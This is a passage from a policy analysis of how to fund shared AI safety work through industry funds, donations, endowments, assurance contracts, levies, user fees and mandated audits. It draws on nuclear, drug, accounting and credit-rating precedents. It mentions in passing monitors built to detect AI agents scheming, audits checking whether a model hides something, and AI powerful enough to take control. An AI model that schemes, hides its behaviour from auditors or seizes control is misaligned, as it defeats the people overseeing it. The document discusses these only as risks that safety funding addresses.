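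Shared safety work is easier to fund because there are few developers. By Olson's test, if three equal developers shared all the gains from a method, any one of them would pay for it alone once the total gain exceeded three times the cost. For a code library with a million equal users, the gain would have to exceed a million times the cost. But the test counts only the developers' own gains, and most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on other people.

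## Donations, industry funds and endowments

Developers and donors can pay for shared safety work voluntarily. Developers can pool money in an industry fund. Donors can give each year or set up an endowment that pays for the work from its investment returns. Both groups can also sign pledges that take effect only under agreed conditions. These arrangements differ in who chooses the work and in how a collapse in AI profits would affect them.

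### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 as a non-profit for cooperation on safety. That October, they set up its AI Safety Fund with three foundations and Jaan Tallinn. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* gives only a combined total of more than $10 million from companies and donors, so the companies paid only part of it. OpenAI and Anthropic together now take in $10 million in less than an hour.

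The fund pays outside researchers for work that any developer can use. The Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, at first ran it independently of the companies, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. The second round drew more than 100 proposals, and the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 winners, who shared a little over $5 million. Among them, Apollo Research is building monitors that look for scheming in an AI agent's outward behaviour, and the biosecurity group SecureBio is testing whether agents could carry out tasks that enable large-scale harm. The Forum's *Latest from the FMF* explains that the fund also helped pay for SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which checks whether a model could help someone do dangerous work with viruses. The fund supported this test even though free riding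 should make shared tests especially hard to pay for.

The Meridian Institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over the fund. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that deal with urgent bottlenecks. The change weakened the fund's independence, because the Forum now chooses the researchers, and its board is made up of representatives of its member companies (the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*), whose models the researchers test.

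The fund could also easily lose its funding. The companies pay fees to the Forum, but they started the fund with a single round of contributions, and a company that never contributes again can still use the published tests. The Core Infrastructure Initiative, which paid OpenSSL's developers after Heartbleed, had three-year funding pledges but still ended.

### The institute that nuclear operators kept paying for

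The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has run on voluntary contributions since American electricity companies founded it in December 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Every company licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has always belonged to it. According to INPO's own account in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), INPO has 22 members and a budget of about $110 million, mostly from dues based on each member's number of sites and reactors. The average member therefore pays up to $5 million a year, so two or three members together pay as much in one year as the AI Safety Fund started with.

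An accident at one nuclear plant can turn the public against all of them. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan led Germany to give up nuclear power. Joseph Rees titled his 1994 book about the American industry *Hostages of Each Other*. Each operator therefore has a reason to care how the others run their plants and to pay somebody to check.

People from other plants do much of the checking. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for the oil industry. It found that an inspection team had about 20 members. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other companies just for that inspection. A team spent two weeks at each site every two years and graded it from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, INPO's president read out every site's grade to the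 chief executives in a private room, and anyone whose plant had a 4 had to explain it in that meeting.

INPO has used this influence against a member. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where workers were sleeping on the job. The government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, ordered the plant to shut down, and INPO criticised the owner's recovery plan so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs.

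Membership of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is voluntary, but the legal duty to insure makes it expensive for nuclear operators to leave. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each reactor site, and only the operators' own mutual insurer provides it. The insurer expects its customers to belong to INPO or prove that their oversight is equally good, which nobody had tried by 2011. Sites with better grades pay lower premiums. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) says that INPO had never needed to suspend a member, but that suspension would limit the member's ability to get insurance.

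INPO also saves its members money. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, says in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. If INPO prevents one shutdown every two years at a member's plants, the savings cover the average dues.

In the early 1980s a typical nuclear plant ran at 63% of its capacity and had six automatic shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median was above 91%, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns. Government rules and operators' experience could explain part of this improvement. Camacho cites 1998 research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns. But peer inspection missed some problems. In 2002 INPO had to write to every plant about damage to the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse, in Ohio, which INPO blamed partly on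 a poor safety culture. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has asked whether a body the industry pays for can be impartial.

INPO's history gives some evidence about what happens to an industry fund when profits come under pressure. Operators kept paying in the states that have opened their electricity markets to competition since 1979. INPO's budget has grown from $81.6 million in 2007, though by less than inflation. However, nuclear plants had customers throughout, so INPO has not been through anything like a collapse of the whole industry.

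New reactor companies may strain INPO's model more than competition did. Camacho reports that only one of nine companies in the American government's pilot programme for new reactors has joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Scott Morris, a former official at the regulator, thinks newcomers see INPO as red tape because they have not yet seen the savings. Some say it is too early to decide, which is reasonable for a company whose reactor is still only a design. But if a company outside INPO has an accident, INPO's members will suffer too.

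Frontier developers are also few, and one company's disaster could hurt the rest. But they have no duty to insure and no regulator as strong as the nuclear one. They compete much more directly than power companies did in 1979, so a developer might refuse to let a rival's engineers inspect its models closely. The oil spill commission had the same worry about drilling companies and their trade secrets. It also warned that a safety body must be separate from the industry's lobbyists, and that self-policing can only supplement government oversight.

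Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027 (The Information, 2026, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*). They based it on FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). It would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. The law requires brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, but membership of the AI body would be voluntary. Six companies have also agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Auditors threaten trade secrets less than inspectors from a rival would, but a company that picks its own auditor can replace one it finds too strict.

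### What antitrust law allows

American law prohibits companies from making agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat price fixing as illegal regardless of the justification, and judge most other agreements by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, argues that most safety cooperation would probably hold up in court, but that uncertainty alone may deter companies. This may be why OpenAI and Anthropic used only models already on sale when they tested each other's models in 2025.

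The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the antitrust risk of funding research jointly. Courts must weigh the benefits of the joint research, and a company that loses a lawsuit pays only actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. A fund that makes grants to outside scientists should therefore carry little risk. A joint promise to stop training a dangerous kind of model is much riskier because it looks like an agreement to restrict output, which the act does not protect.

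The government could make the law on cooperation between developers clearer. Felstead suggests that Congress protect pauses that respond to a specific danger, for a limited time and subject to review. Regulators could also replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024, or developers could ask the Justice Department for its opinion on a particular plan. Clearer law would remove one excuse for not cooperating, but it would not give a developer a reason to pay.

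### When donations replace company spending

Donors can act faster than an industry body, since one person can approve a grant without asking competitors. They can also fund work that no company wants. But relying on donors makes the field dependent on a few fortunes, as the loss of the FTX Future Fund showed. A gift may also fund some work that would have happened without it.

Suppose a developer can buy tests of its own models in blocks of $10 million. The first block saves it $30 million in expected losses, the second $15 million and the third $6 million, so it buys two. If a donor then offers to pay for $10 million of the same tests, the developer still wants $20 million of testing in total, so it cuts its own spending to $10 million. Total testing stays the same, and the developer is $10 million richer. The donor increases testing only by paying for more than the two blocks the developer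 would have bought anyway.

Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian showed in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (1986) that moving income between contributors to a shared good doesn't change the total given, provided nobody loses more than they were giving. Suppose two people give $6 million and $4 million, and somebody moves $2 million of income from the first to the second. The first then gives $4 million and the second $6 million, so the total is still $10 million and each has as much left for private spending as before. A government that taxes the contributors to pay for the same good likewise displaces their gifts dollar for dollar. If it also taxes people who gave nothing, the total rises.

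The result depends on the strong assumptions that contributors care about the total and not about whose money pays for it, and that each takes the others' gifts as fixed. People often enjoy giving for its own sake, so they may not cut back as the theory predicts. A company that cares only about profit fits the assumptions better.

Some people in AI safety think that developers will do as much safety work as their commercial interests justify. On this view, a donor who pays for research that a developer would have produced a few months later mostly saves that developer money, or saves every developer money if the research is published. Some also argue that visible failures frighten companies and governments into acting, so a donor who prevents small failures may also prevent the stronger rules that would have followed. Supporters of these arguments conclude that donors should pay for ambitious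 research that no company would attempt, for ways to verify international treaties, and for political advocacy.

The commercial argument is sound where developers already pay, as they do for making products reliable, but it covers less ground than it seems to:

- Nothing is crowded out where a developer would have spent nothing, which is probably true of many shared tests and incident reports.
- A free test can lead a developer to spend more, because it then needs staff to run the test and fix what they find.
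- A careless developer may adopt a method only because it is free.
- An independent tester's results are worth something to the public even if the developer ran the same test, since the developer has a reason to report good news.

Nobody can say how large the effect is without knowing developers' safety budgets.

The political argument is much weaker. It relies on failures that are large enough to frighten people, small enough to survive, and likely to produce good laws. Open-source software gives little reason to expect this, since xz was neglected even after its near miss. Supporters also accept that once AI systems are powerful enough to take control, a failure would no longer serve as a warning.

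A fall in profits would make donations more useful. Suppose a rival catches up with the developer in the example and halves what the developer has to lose, so that the blocks of testing save it $15 million, $7.5 million and $3 million. The developer now buys only one block. A $20 million donation would have added no testing before the fall, but afterwards it adds $10 million of testing. Donors therefore have a reason to keep money in reserve for when developers stop paying.

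### How large an endowment would have to be

An endowment is a reserve meant to last. Its trustees invest the money and spend only a small part each year, called the draw. With a 4% draw, an endowment needs $50 million ÷ 0.04, or $1.25 billion, to pay out $50 million a year forever. This works only if the investments earn at least 4% a year after fees and inflation. If they earn 3%, the money runs out after about 47 years, and the endowment would need $1.67 billion to last forever. American private foundations must generally pay out about 5% of their assets each year, so an endowment with a 4% draw would need a different legal form.

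Replacing the $1.85 billion that the thirteen philanthropic funders expect to give in 2026 would take an endowment of about $46 billion. That is more than a quarter of the OpenAI Foundation's assets, but its OpenAI shares would lose their value in an AI crash, when the money was needed. An endowment funded with AI shares would therefore protect safety work only if the shares were sold before the crash.

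Suppose a donor has $1.25 billion of AI shares and draws 4% a year. The annual payment depends on how much the donor has moved into other assets, which keep their value in this example.

| | AI shares double | AI shares fall 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Sell nothing | $100m | $10m |
| Sell half | $75m | $30m |
| Sell everything | $50m | $50m |

If these were the only two outcomes, keeping the shares would pay more on average whenever the chance of doubling was above 44%. A donor who is optimistic about AI might well put that chance higher. FTX's bankruptcy estate would have made far more by keeping its Anthropic shares.

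But these averages ignore differences in how useful a dollar would be in a boom and in a crash. After a crash, other donors would be poorer and developers would have cut their own safety spending, so a grant would be less likely to fund work they would have paid for anyway. The opposite argument is that a boom brings more powerful AI and so more danger, which makes money more valuable when AI shares are high. However, a boom would also leave developers and their staff with plenty to give, so one more rich donor would matter less. This favours selling a large part of the shares, even for a donor who expects the price to rise.

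An endowment invested in an American stock index fund would still be exposed to AI, because the technology companies investing most heavily in AI make up a large part of the American stock market. If they were a third of the fund and fell by 80%, the fund would lose about 27%, and the $50 million payment would drop to about $37 million. Government bonds would be safer but would probably earn less than 4% after inflation.

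Shareholders may not be able to sell when they want to. Most Anthropic employees have to wait until spring 2027, and OpenAI's shares do not trade on a stock exchange. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) notes that Anthropic's sale of shares at a valuation of $1.3 trillion did not calm AI investors. A foundation that sold a fixed fraction of its shares every few months would at least not have to guess when the price was highest.

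The strongest objection to endowments is that the work is urgent. According to Hashim and colleagues, some people expect AI that can train its own, more powerful successor as soon as the summer of 2027. If the next three years are decisive, an endowment of $1.25 billion would pay out only $150 million, or 12%, in that time. Spending it all over those three years would provide more than $400 million a year. But safety groups may not be able to hire fast enough to use that much, and if the decisive years came later, no money would be left.

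At a return of 4%, a $1.25 billion fund spent down over ten years could pay out about $154 million a year, three times as much as a perpetual endowment of the same size. A donor who wanted to provide $50 million a year for ten years would need about $406 million. Ten years would probably cover both the period that worries people most and the aftermath of a crash, so there seems to be little reason to set aside three times as much money to fund safety research decades from now.

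### Pledges that depend on other people, or on profits

Endowments need a rich donor, but companies that want the same work done can fund it through a binding agreement with one another. In the earlier example, each of twenty companies pledges to pay $0.5 million for $2 million of protection, but only if all of them sign. This is an assurance contract. It may fail even though every company would gain from it, because a company that expects another to refuse has no reason to sign.

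In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a remedy called a dominant assurance contract. An organiser promises to pay each company that signs, say, $20,000 if the contract fails. A company that signs gains $1.5 million if all the others sign and $20,000 if any of them refuses. Signing is better in both cases, so all twenty sign and the organiser pays nothing. The organiser can lose at most $380,000, if nineteen sign and one refuses. A foundation could take that risk to get $10 million a year of shared work.

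The contract only solves free riding between companies. If most of the losses fall on the public and the fix is worth just $0.4 million to each company, no company will want to pay $0.5 million. Nineteen companies could even sign, let the twentieth refuse, and collect the organiser's money. A donor could solve this by paying $3 million of the cost, which would cut each company's share to $0.35 million and bring in $7 million that the companies would not otherwise have spent.

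In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause, a pledge by AI developers to give away part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough in AI could produce them. The expected cost of signing is low because a company will probably never have to pay, and the pledge binds the company before it is rich enough to resist.

Suppose a developer promises the public 20% of its annual profit above a threshold of 1% of the world's economic output, which is more than $1 trillion. If the threshold is $1.1 trillion, a profit of $1.5 trillion would bring the public $80 billion, and a profit of $1 trillion would bring nothing. Even Alphabet earns only about an eighth of the threshold, so AI could be very profitable for years without the clause paying out. The clause would pay nothing if profits disappeared, and by the time profits were high enough to trigger it, safety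 researchers would probably have plenty of other rich donors.

### How the voluntary models would fare in the four cases

| | A: competition | B: rents move | C: collapse | D: state control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry fund | Keeps work that saves members money | Needs chipmakers and cloud companies to join | Loses members that fail or run short of cash | Depends on what the state lets companies spend |
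| Yearly donations | Fall with donors' AI shares | Fall, unless donors also own shares in the companies that gain | Fall most, as other shares drop too | Fall if shareholders lose their claim to profits |
| Endowment already out of AI shares | Keeps paying | Keeps paying | Shrinks somewhat with the wider market | Keeps paying, unless the state taxes it |
| Assurance contract | Works if each member still gains more than it pays | Works on the same condition | Fails if members cannot pay | Matters little, since the state can order payment |
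| Windfall Clause | Pays nothing | Pays nothing, unless the companies that gain have signed and pass the threshold | Pays nothing | Pays nothing if the state takes or caps the profits |

An industry fund has the best prospects in Case B. Microsoft and Google already pay into the AI Safety Fund and would still have large profits from cloud computing. Nvidia earns far more from AI than any developer and would lose sales if a disaster turned the public against the technology, so it has the kind of stake in other companies' safety that has kept nuclear operators paying. But it sells chips to nearly every developer and might not want to fund research that leads to limits on their purchases.

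In Case C, when people commit money matters more than how much they are willing to give. A donor who waits until the crash to sell AI shares will have lost most of the money, and a company that waits until then to sign a funding contract may not have the cash to pay. Of the arrangements in the table, only an endowment can hold money that no longer depends on AI companies, and someone has to create it while AI shares are still expensive.

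## Levies, fees, required audits and insurance

Donations, industry funds and endowments all need somebody with money to spare. A law can instead require every company in an industry to pay. This can raise money even when no company earns above-normal profits, because customers end up paying the charge.

### How companies without rent can pay

Suppose ten identical companies sell the same AI service. Each unit costs $10 to supply, including training and the return investors need, and competition has pushed the price down to $10. The government charges every company $0.10 a unit to pay for safety work. No company can absorb this for long, because it would lose money on every sale, so the price rises to $10.10. The companies still cover their costs, and their customers pay for the work. For any unit cost *c* and charge *t*, the price rises from *c* to *c* + *t*. The share of a charge that ends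 up in the price is its pass-through, which here is 100%.

If only one of the ten companies had to pay, it would need to charge $10.10 while the others charged $10, and its customers would leave. A developer that earns no economic rent therefore can't afford to give $0.10 a unit voluntarily, but it can pay that amount if the law makes its rivals pay it too. The industry would sell a little less at the higher price, so some companies might shrink.

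Pass-through is lower when a company still earns rent. Suppose one developer has a much better model than its competitors, and customers buy 100 − *P* units at a price of *P* dollars. The developer earns the most by setting its price halfway between $100 and its unit cost, so it charges $60 if a unit costs $20. A levy of $2 a unit raises the most profitable price to $61, so customers pay half of the levy and the developer pays the other half out of its rent.

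A charge on scarce computing power has a similar result. Suppose data-centre owners rent out all their chips at $10 an hour, and each hour costs them $4 to supply. If the government charges them $1 an hour, the number of chips stays the same in the short run, so customers still pay $10 and the owners' margin falls from $6 to $5. If AI's rents moved from developers to their suppliers, a charge on computing power would collect some of those rents.

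In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) suggest paying for AI oversight with rent taxes, which apply to profits above a threshold, and user fees, which regulated companies pay towards the cost of regulating them. A rent tax would raise nothing if competition pushed profits below the threshold, but a user fee would still bring in money. Faivre and Cen also describe a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders that would start a public fund with a one-time levy of shares from large AI companies. Until the fund sold those shares, it would be as exposed to an AI crash as the OpenAI Foundation is.

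Nobody has measured how much of an AI levy customers would pay. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, list this as a question for further research and worry that higher prices would exclude people who can only just afford AI. A levy of $0.10 on a $10 service would force few people to give up the service.

### Who could avoid the charge

Developers can pass a charge on to customers in full only if every seller has to pay it. If a country charges only the developers based there, foreign developers can undercut them. Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write. They would charge it based on where the customer is, as most countries do with sales taxes, so foreign and local developers would pay on the same terms. Foreign governments may still object, as the United States did when it threatened tariffs against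 countries that taxed the sales of its internet companies.

Levies are harder to collect on open-weight models. A government can charge a cloud company that hosts one, but a business that downloads the model and runs it on its own machines buys nothing from an AI seller. Irwin and colleagues call this a core problem for their proposal. They suggest researching an international register of advanced chips and ways to check what those chips are doing.

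Avoidance matters more at higher rates. A business that spends $10 million a year on AI would save $10,000 by escaping a 0.1% levy, which is not enough to pay an engineer to run its own model. Escaping a 10% tax would save it $1 million, enough to pay several. A government could therefore ignore most avoidance of a small levy. If 30% of spending escaped the 0.1% levy, a rate of 0.143% would make up the loss.

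Charges on computing power have different gaps. Faivre and Cen point out that a tax on rented computing would encourage large companies to build their own data centres, which the biggest developers are already doing. A government could charge for all data-centre use, but a company that uses its own chips pays no price that could be taxed, so the charge would have to be a fixed sum per unit of computing. Companies might then move the computing to a country without the charge, and customers would probably not notice. A tax only on sales to customers would miss the computing that developers use to train models.

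### What to charge for

A 0.1% levy on OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue of $100 billion would raise $100 million a year. A charge on computing power could raise the same amount at first, but the amounts raised would soon diverge.

| What changes | Revenue | 0.1% levy on revenue raises | Charge per unit of computing raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $100bn | $100m | $100m (0.1% of revenue) |
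| Prices fall 90%, with the same use and computing | $10bn | $10m | $100m (1%) |
| Prices fall 90%, and use and computing grow tenfold | $100bn | $100m | $1bn (1%) |
| Prices fall 90% because each task needs 90% less computing, with the same use | $10bn | $10m | $10m (0.1%) |
| Prices fall 90% for the same reason, and use grows tenfold | $100bn | $100m | $100m (0.1%) |

The 90% fall is plausible. Anthropic's prices in the first half of 2026 could have dropped by about 85% before they reached the cost of serving its customers. If competition pushed prices down that far, safety work funded by a levy on revenue would lose most of its money, much as it would if it depended on voluntary contributions from developers.

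A charge per unit of computing protects the income it raises when developers lose their margins or chips get cheaper. It does not protect that income when engineers find ways to do the same work with less computing, as they have for years. If use grows faster than efficiency, the charge may raise far more than anyone planned to spend. A government would have to review the rate often, and developers would lobby against every increase.

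Irwin and colleagues prefer taxing tokens to taxing computing operations. In their example, a model learns to write the same 1,000 tokens with half the operations, which would halve a tax on operations but leave a tax on tokens unchanged. But they also describe their token tax as a percentage of the customer's bill, so it would halve too if the saving led the developer to halve its price. Only a fixed sum per token would stay the same, and developers could reduce even that tax by fitting more text into each token. Irwin and colleagues would also exempt services that one business sells to another. That may suit a tax meant to replace lost income tax, but a safety levy with this exemption would exclude much of what Anthropic sells.

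Electricity is easier to measure, because utilities already meter it. According to Faivre and Cen, Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. The difficulty is separating the electricity a data centre uses for AI from the electricity it uses for other work.

Alternatively, the law could fix the total and divide it among developers according to their share of sales or computing. A regulator that needed $100 million would collect that amount whether the industry's revenue was $100 billion or $10 billion, and the industry could afford it at either level. Much larger programmes would be harder to fund in a bad year. Replacing the philanthropic safety funding lost in an AI crash, $558 million in the middle estimate, would take 0.56% of $100 billion in revenue but 5.6% of $10 billion.

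### What has gone wrong with other industries' fees

Several American regulators already set their fees by starting from the total they need to raise. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) bases its rates on the money it needs and the number of applications it expects. According to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*, a company pays $4.6 million to apply for approval of a drug with clinical data, and the agency's base income from prescription-drug fees will be about $1.5 billion. Foreign companies cannot avoid the fees, because they need the agency's permission to sell in the United States. Foreign factories that make generic drugs pay $15,000 a year more than domestic ones.

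Drug companies accept the fees partly because they buy faster decisions, which gives the companies influence over how the money is spent. For the first ten years, from 1992, the law let the agency spend it on reviewing new drugs but not on monitoring those already on sale. The fees also lapse unless Congress renews them every five years, and the agency negotiates the terms with the industry each time. The current authority expires in September 2027, according to FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. A levy on AI companies would be most useful for work they don't want to fund, such as searching for dangers that customers don't notice, but negotiations like these would probably cut that work first.

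The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) sets out how the commission will recover $818.8 million of its $971.5 million budget from the companies it regulates. The commission charges for reviews and inspections by the hour, at $337 for most customers. It divides the remaining cost of overseeing working reactors equally among all 95 of them, which comes to $5,554,000 each. A plant owes this fee whether or not it made money that year, and if the number of reactors falls while the total cost stays the same, the fee for each remaining reactor rises.

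If ten reactors closed and the cost stayed the same, each of the other 85 would owe about $6.2 million. The higher fee would make the weakest plants more likely to close, and further closures would raise it again. The law limits these increases by capping the fee, at $6.5 million for 2026. On these figures, the fee would reach the cap once 15 reactors had closed, and the commission would then have to spend less or find other money. *Unlocking Advanced Nuclear Innovation* (Gilbert, Greenwald and Ibarra, 2021) reports that the commission's budget fell by more than 30% from the mid-2010s, as plants closed and applications dried up, and that it lost a quarter of its staff.

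Gilbert and colleagues, who wrote for a group that promotes new reactor designs, also object that hourly fees disadvantage the first company to submit a new kind of reactor. That company pays while the commission's staff learn how to assess the design, and later applicants get a cheaper review. The first developer of a new kind of AI system would face the same problem if a regulator charged it for the time spent designing a test. Congress has since lowered the hourly rate for advanced reactors, and the 2026 rule caps the bill for many reviews, so taxpayers have to make up the difference.

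Few companies develop frontier AI, so a levy on them would have few payers. If five developers shared $100 million equally and two failed, the other three would each owe about $33 million instead of $20 million. The survivors would probably have taken over the failed companies' customers, so a levy based on sales would burden them less than an equal split.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American companies, has a broader funding base. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress chose to fund it through fees on listed companies and brokers, who rely on audits. Thousands of companies split the cost according to their market value, so if one industry's share prices collapsed, other companies would pay more and the total would stay the same.

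Politicians can still cut a regulator's income when it comes from a fee on companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve the budget of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, and the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, had complained for years about board members' salaries. Ho (2025), in *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*, reports that the fee would fall from $375.9 million in 2025 to $306 million in 2026, and the board chair's pay by 52%. Atkins said that the fee "functions as a tax on public companies and broker-dealers", according to King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026). The government's automatic spending cuts also apply to the board, although its money comes from companies, so it has to hold back $20.6 million of its budget for the year, according to the SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight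 Board Budget* (2026). The cuts may not have done much damage, since one board member said that the board had underspent its budget by more than 7% a year on average since 2018.

Superfund, the American programme that cleans up land contaminated with hazardous waste, was originally funded mostly by taxes on oil, chemicals and company income. *Information on the Program's Funding and Status*, a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, puts payments from these taxes at about $13.5 billion between 1981 and 1998. Congress let the taxes expire at the end of 1995. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Superfund Taxes or General Revenues*, the fund's uncommitted balance fell from $3.8 billion in 1996 to zero by the end of the 2003 fiscal year. General taxpayers paid a growing share of the cost. Congress later revived the tax on chemicals from 2022 and the tax on oil from 2023.

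Superfund's taxes on chemical and oil companies ended because the law behind them expired, while the companies could still pay. Its reserve kept the work going for seven years. An AI safety levy would be more secure with no expiry date and a reserve covering a few years of spending. The law would also have to restrict the money to safety work. Faivre and Cen warn that a government can otherwise spend it on anything.

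### When the tested company pays the tester

A law can also require companies to buy a service from an independent provider. This avoids the need for a public fund, but the provider then depends on the company it judges.

Credit rating agencies, which grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, are the best-known example. Until about 1970 investors paid for the ratings, but photocopying made it easy to share them without paying, so the agencies began to charge the borrowers instead. This solved the free-riding problem, since every borrower that wanted a rating had to buy one. But a borrower that expected a poor grade could take its business to another agency. In the years before 2008 the agencies gave their highest grade to huge numbers of bonds backed by risky mortgages. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission later found that 83% of the mortgage securities that received this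 grade from Moody's in 2006 were eventually downgraded. Bad models and a lack of data on falling house prices contributed to the failure, as well as the payment system.

AI testers have dealt with this in opposite ways. METR refuses both money from AI companies and donations from frontier developers' employees. Its income comes from foundations, individual donors and governments. METR's *Why donate?* presents this wide range of donors as the way to keep its evaluations trustworthy.

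METR's policy of not accepting money from frontier developers makes it more expensive to run. Its founder, Barnes, explains in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that it has to compete with those companies for staff. METR also uses a large amount of free computing from the developers, in the form of tokens, for its tests and its own engineering. A developer could stop providing it if a report annoyed the company or if it could no longer afford the gift. An AI crash could also reduce METR's other funding, because its supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose two main donors have owned part of Anthropic.

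Apollo Research asks the companies it tests to pay market rates. According to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo refuses any payment that depends on the result, takes no grants or investments from companies it tests, and keeps staff who own shares in a company away from its evaluation. These rules remove the crudest conflicts of interest, but a developer could still choose a more lenient tester the next year, or stop buying tests if it ran into financial trouble.

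In July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Starting in 2028, it requires frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). California's and New York's laws do not require this. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the Illinois law covers any developer whose models people in the state can use, which in practice means every major developer in the world. Foreign developers above the threshold must therefore pay for audits just as American ones do, if Illinois can enforce the law against them.

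This would keep some evaluation work funded even without rent, because every large developer has to buy it and can include it in its prices. According to MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, auditors must check whether a developer follows its own published safety framework, whether its internal controls work, and whether there are important gaps. A developer with a vague framework will find it easier to pass. But auditors do not have to invent better tests or study how to make models safer, so the law creates hardly any income for the shared research that is most likely to go unfunded.

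The revenue threshold would also exempt some developers from audits just as their money ran short. If prices fell by 90%, a developer with $4 billion in sales would drop to $400 million and no longer need an auditor, though its models would be as capable as before. A threshold based on the computing power used for training would not have this problem. The fines are small, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If a thorough audit cost $10 million, a developer that cared only about money might prefer the fine, although the bad publicity could cost it more.

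Developers will choose their own auditors under the Illinois law, as borrowers choose their rating agencies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends borrowing rules from financial auditing, including public registers of conflicts of interest, limits on selling other services to the same client, and a waiting period for staff who move between auditors and developers. It also discusses capping the share of an auditor's income that comes from one client, which would be difficult in a small industry. With a 15% cap, an auditor that worked only for frontier developers would need at least seven of them as clients. It could take other work, as the paper suggests, but an auditor that mostly examined ordinary software might be worse at finding dangerous behaviour in models.

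Pooling the fees would deal with the conflict more directly. Developers would pay into a common fund, and a public body would assign and pay the auditors. There is good evidence for this from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues assigned some factories an auditor at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more honestly, and the factories then cut their pollution. The experiment made all these changes together, so it can't show how much of the improvement was due to the pooled fees alone. It is also far easier to repeat a pollution measurement than to recheck a judgment about whether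 a model is hiding something.

If six developers each needed a $10 million audit, a pool would cost them $60 million in total, or 0.06% of $100 billion in sales. But it is hard to take the choice of auditor away from the companies that pay, as the example of credit rating agencies shows. After the financial crisis, Congress told the SEC to study a system in which someone other than the issuer would choose the agency that rates complicated securities. The SEC published its study in 2012 and never adopted the system.

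### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union has put the cost of securing open-source software on companies that build it into their products. The Cyber Resilience Act became law in 2024, and most of its duties apply from December 2027. It covers hardware and software that connects to other devices or networks. A company that sells a router in the EU with the OpenSSL library inside has to check that the library doesn't make the router insecure, and must normally provide security updates for at least five years. If the company finds a flaw in the library, it has to tell the maintainers and share any fix it writes. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide sales, whichever is higher.

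Volunteers who publish code without selling it have no such duties. Foundations that support open-source projects have light duties and face no fines. Manufacturers that sell in the EU, including foreign ones, bear the cost, so they can pass it on to buyers even if they compete fiercely.

The act takes an unusual approach to free riding. It makes unmaintained software more expensive to use, without requiring anybody to pay a maintainer. Suppose a thousand manufacturers each spend €5,000 a year checking the same library. Together they spend €5 million, mostly on repeating one another's work, and half of that would pay several full-time developers to maintain the library. A maintainer could sell them the evidence they need, as OpenSSL already sells help with security certificates. The act allows voluntary schemes in which somebody vouches for an open-source project's security, which might create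 a market for such evidence.

The law might also make things worse for maintainers, who already receive too many reports, because manufacturers could meet their duty to report flaws by sending them more unchecked ones. Each manufacturer would still prefer that another paid for the library, so the law gives the thousand companies a common interest but leaves them to organise the payment themselves.

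A similar rule for AI would make companies responsible for the models they build into their products. The present act only partly does this, because it generally excludes services that run entirely on the seller's servers, and most people use frontier models through such services. Such a rule would create demand for tests of how a model behaves inside a particular product, but hardly any for research on risks to the general public.

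### Liability and insurance

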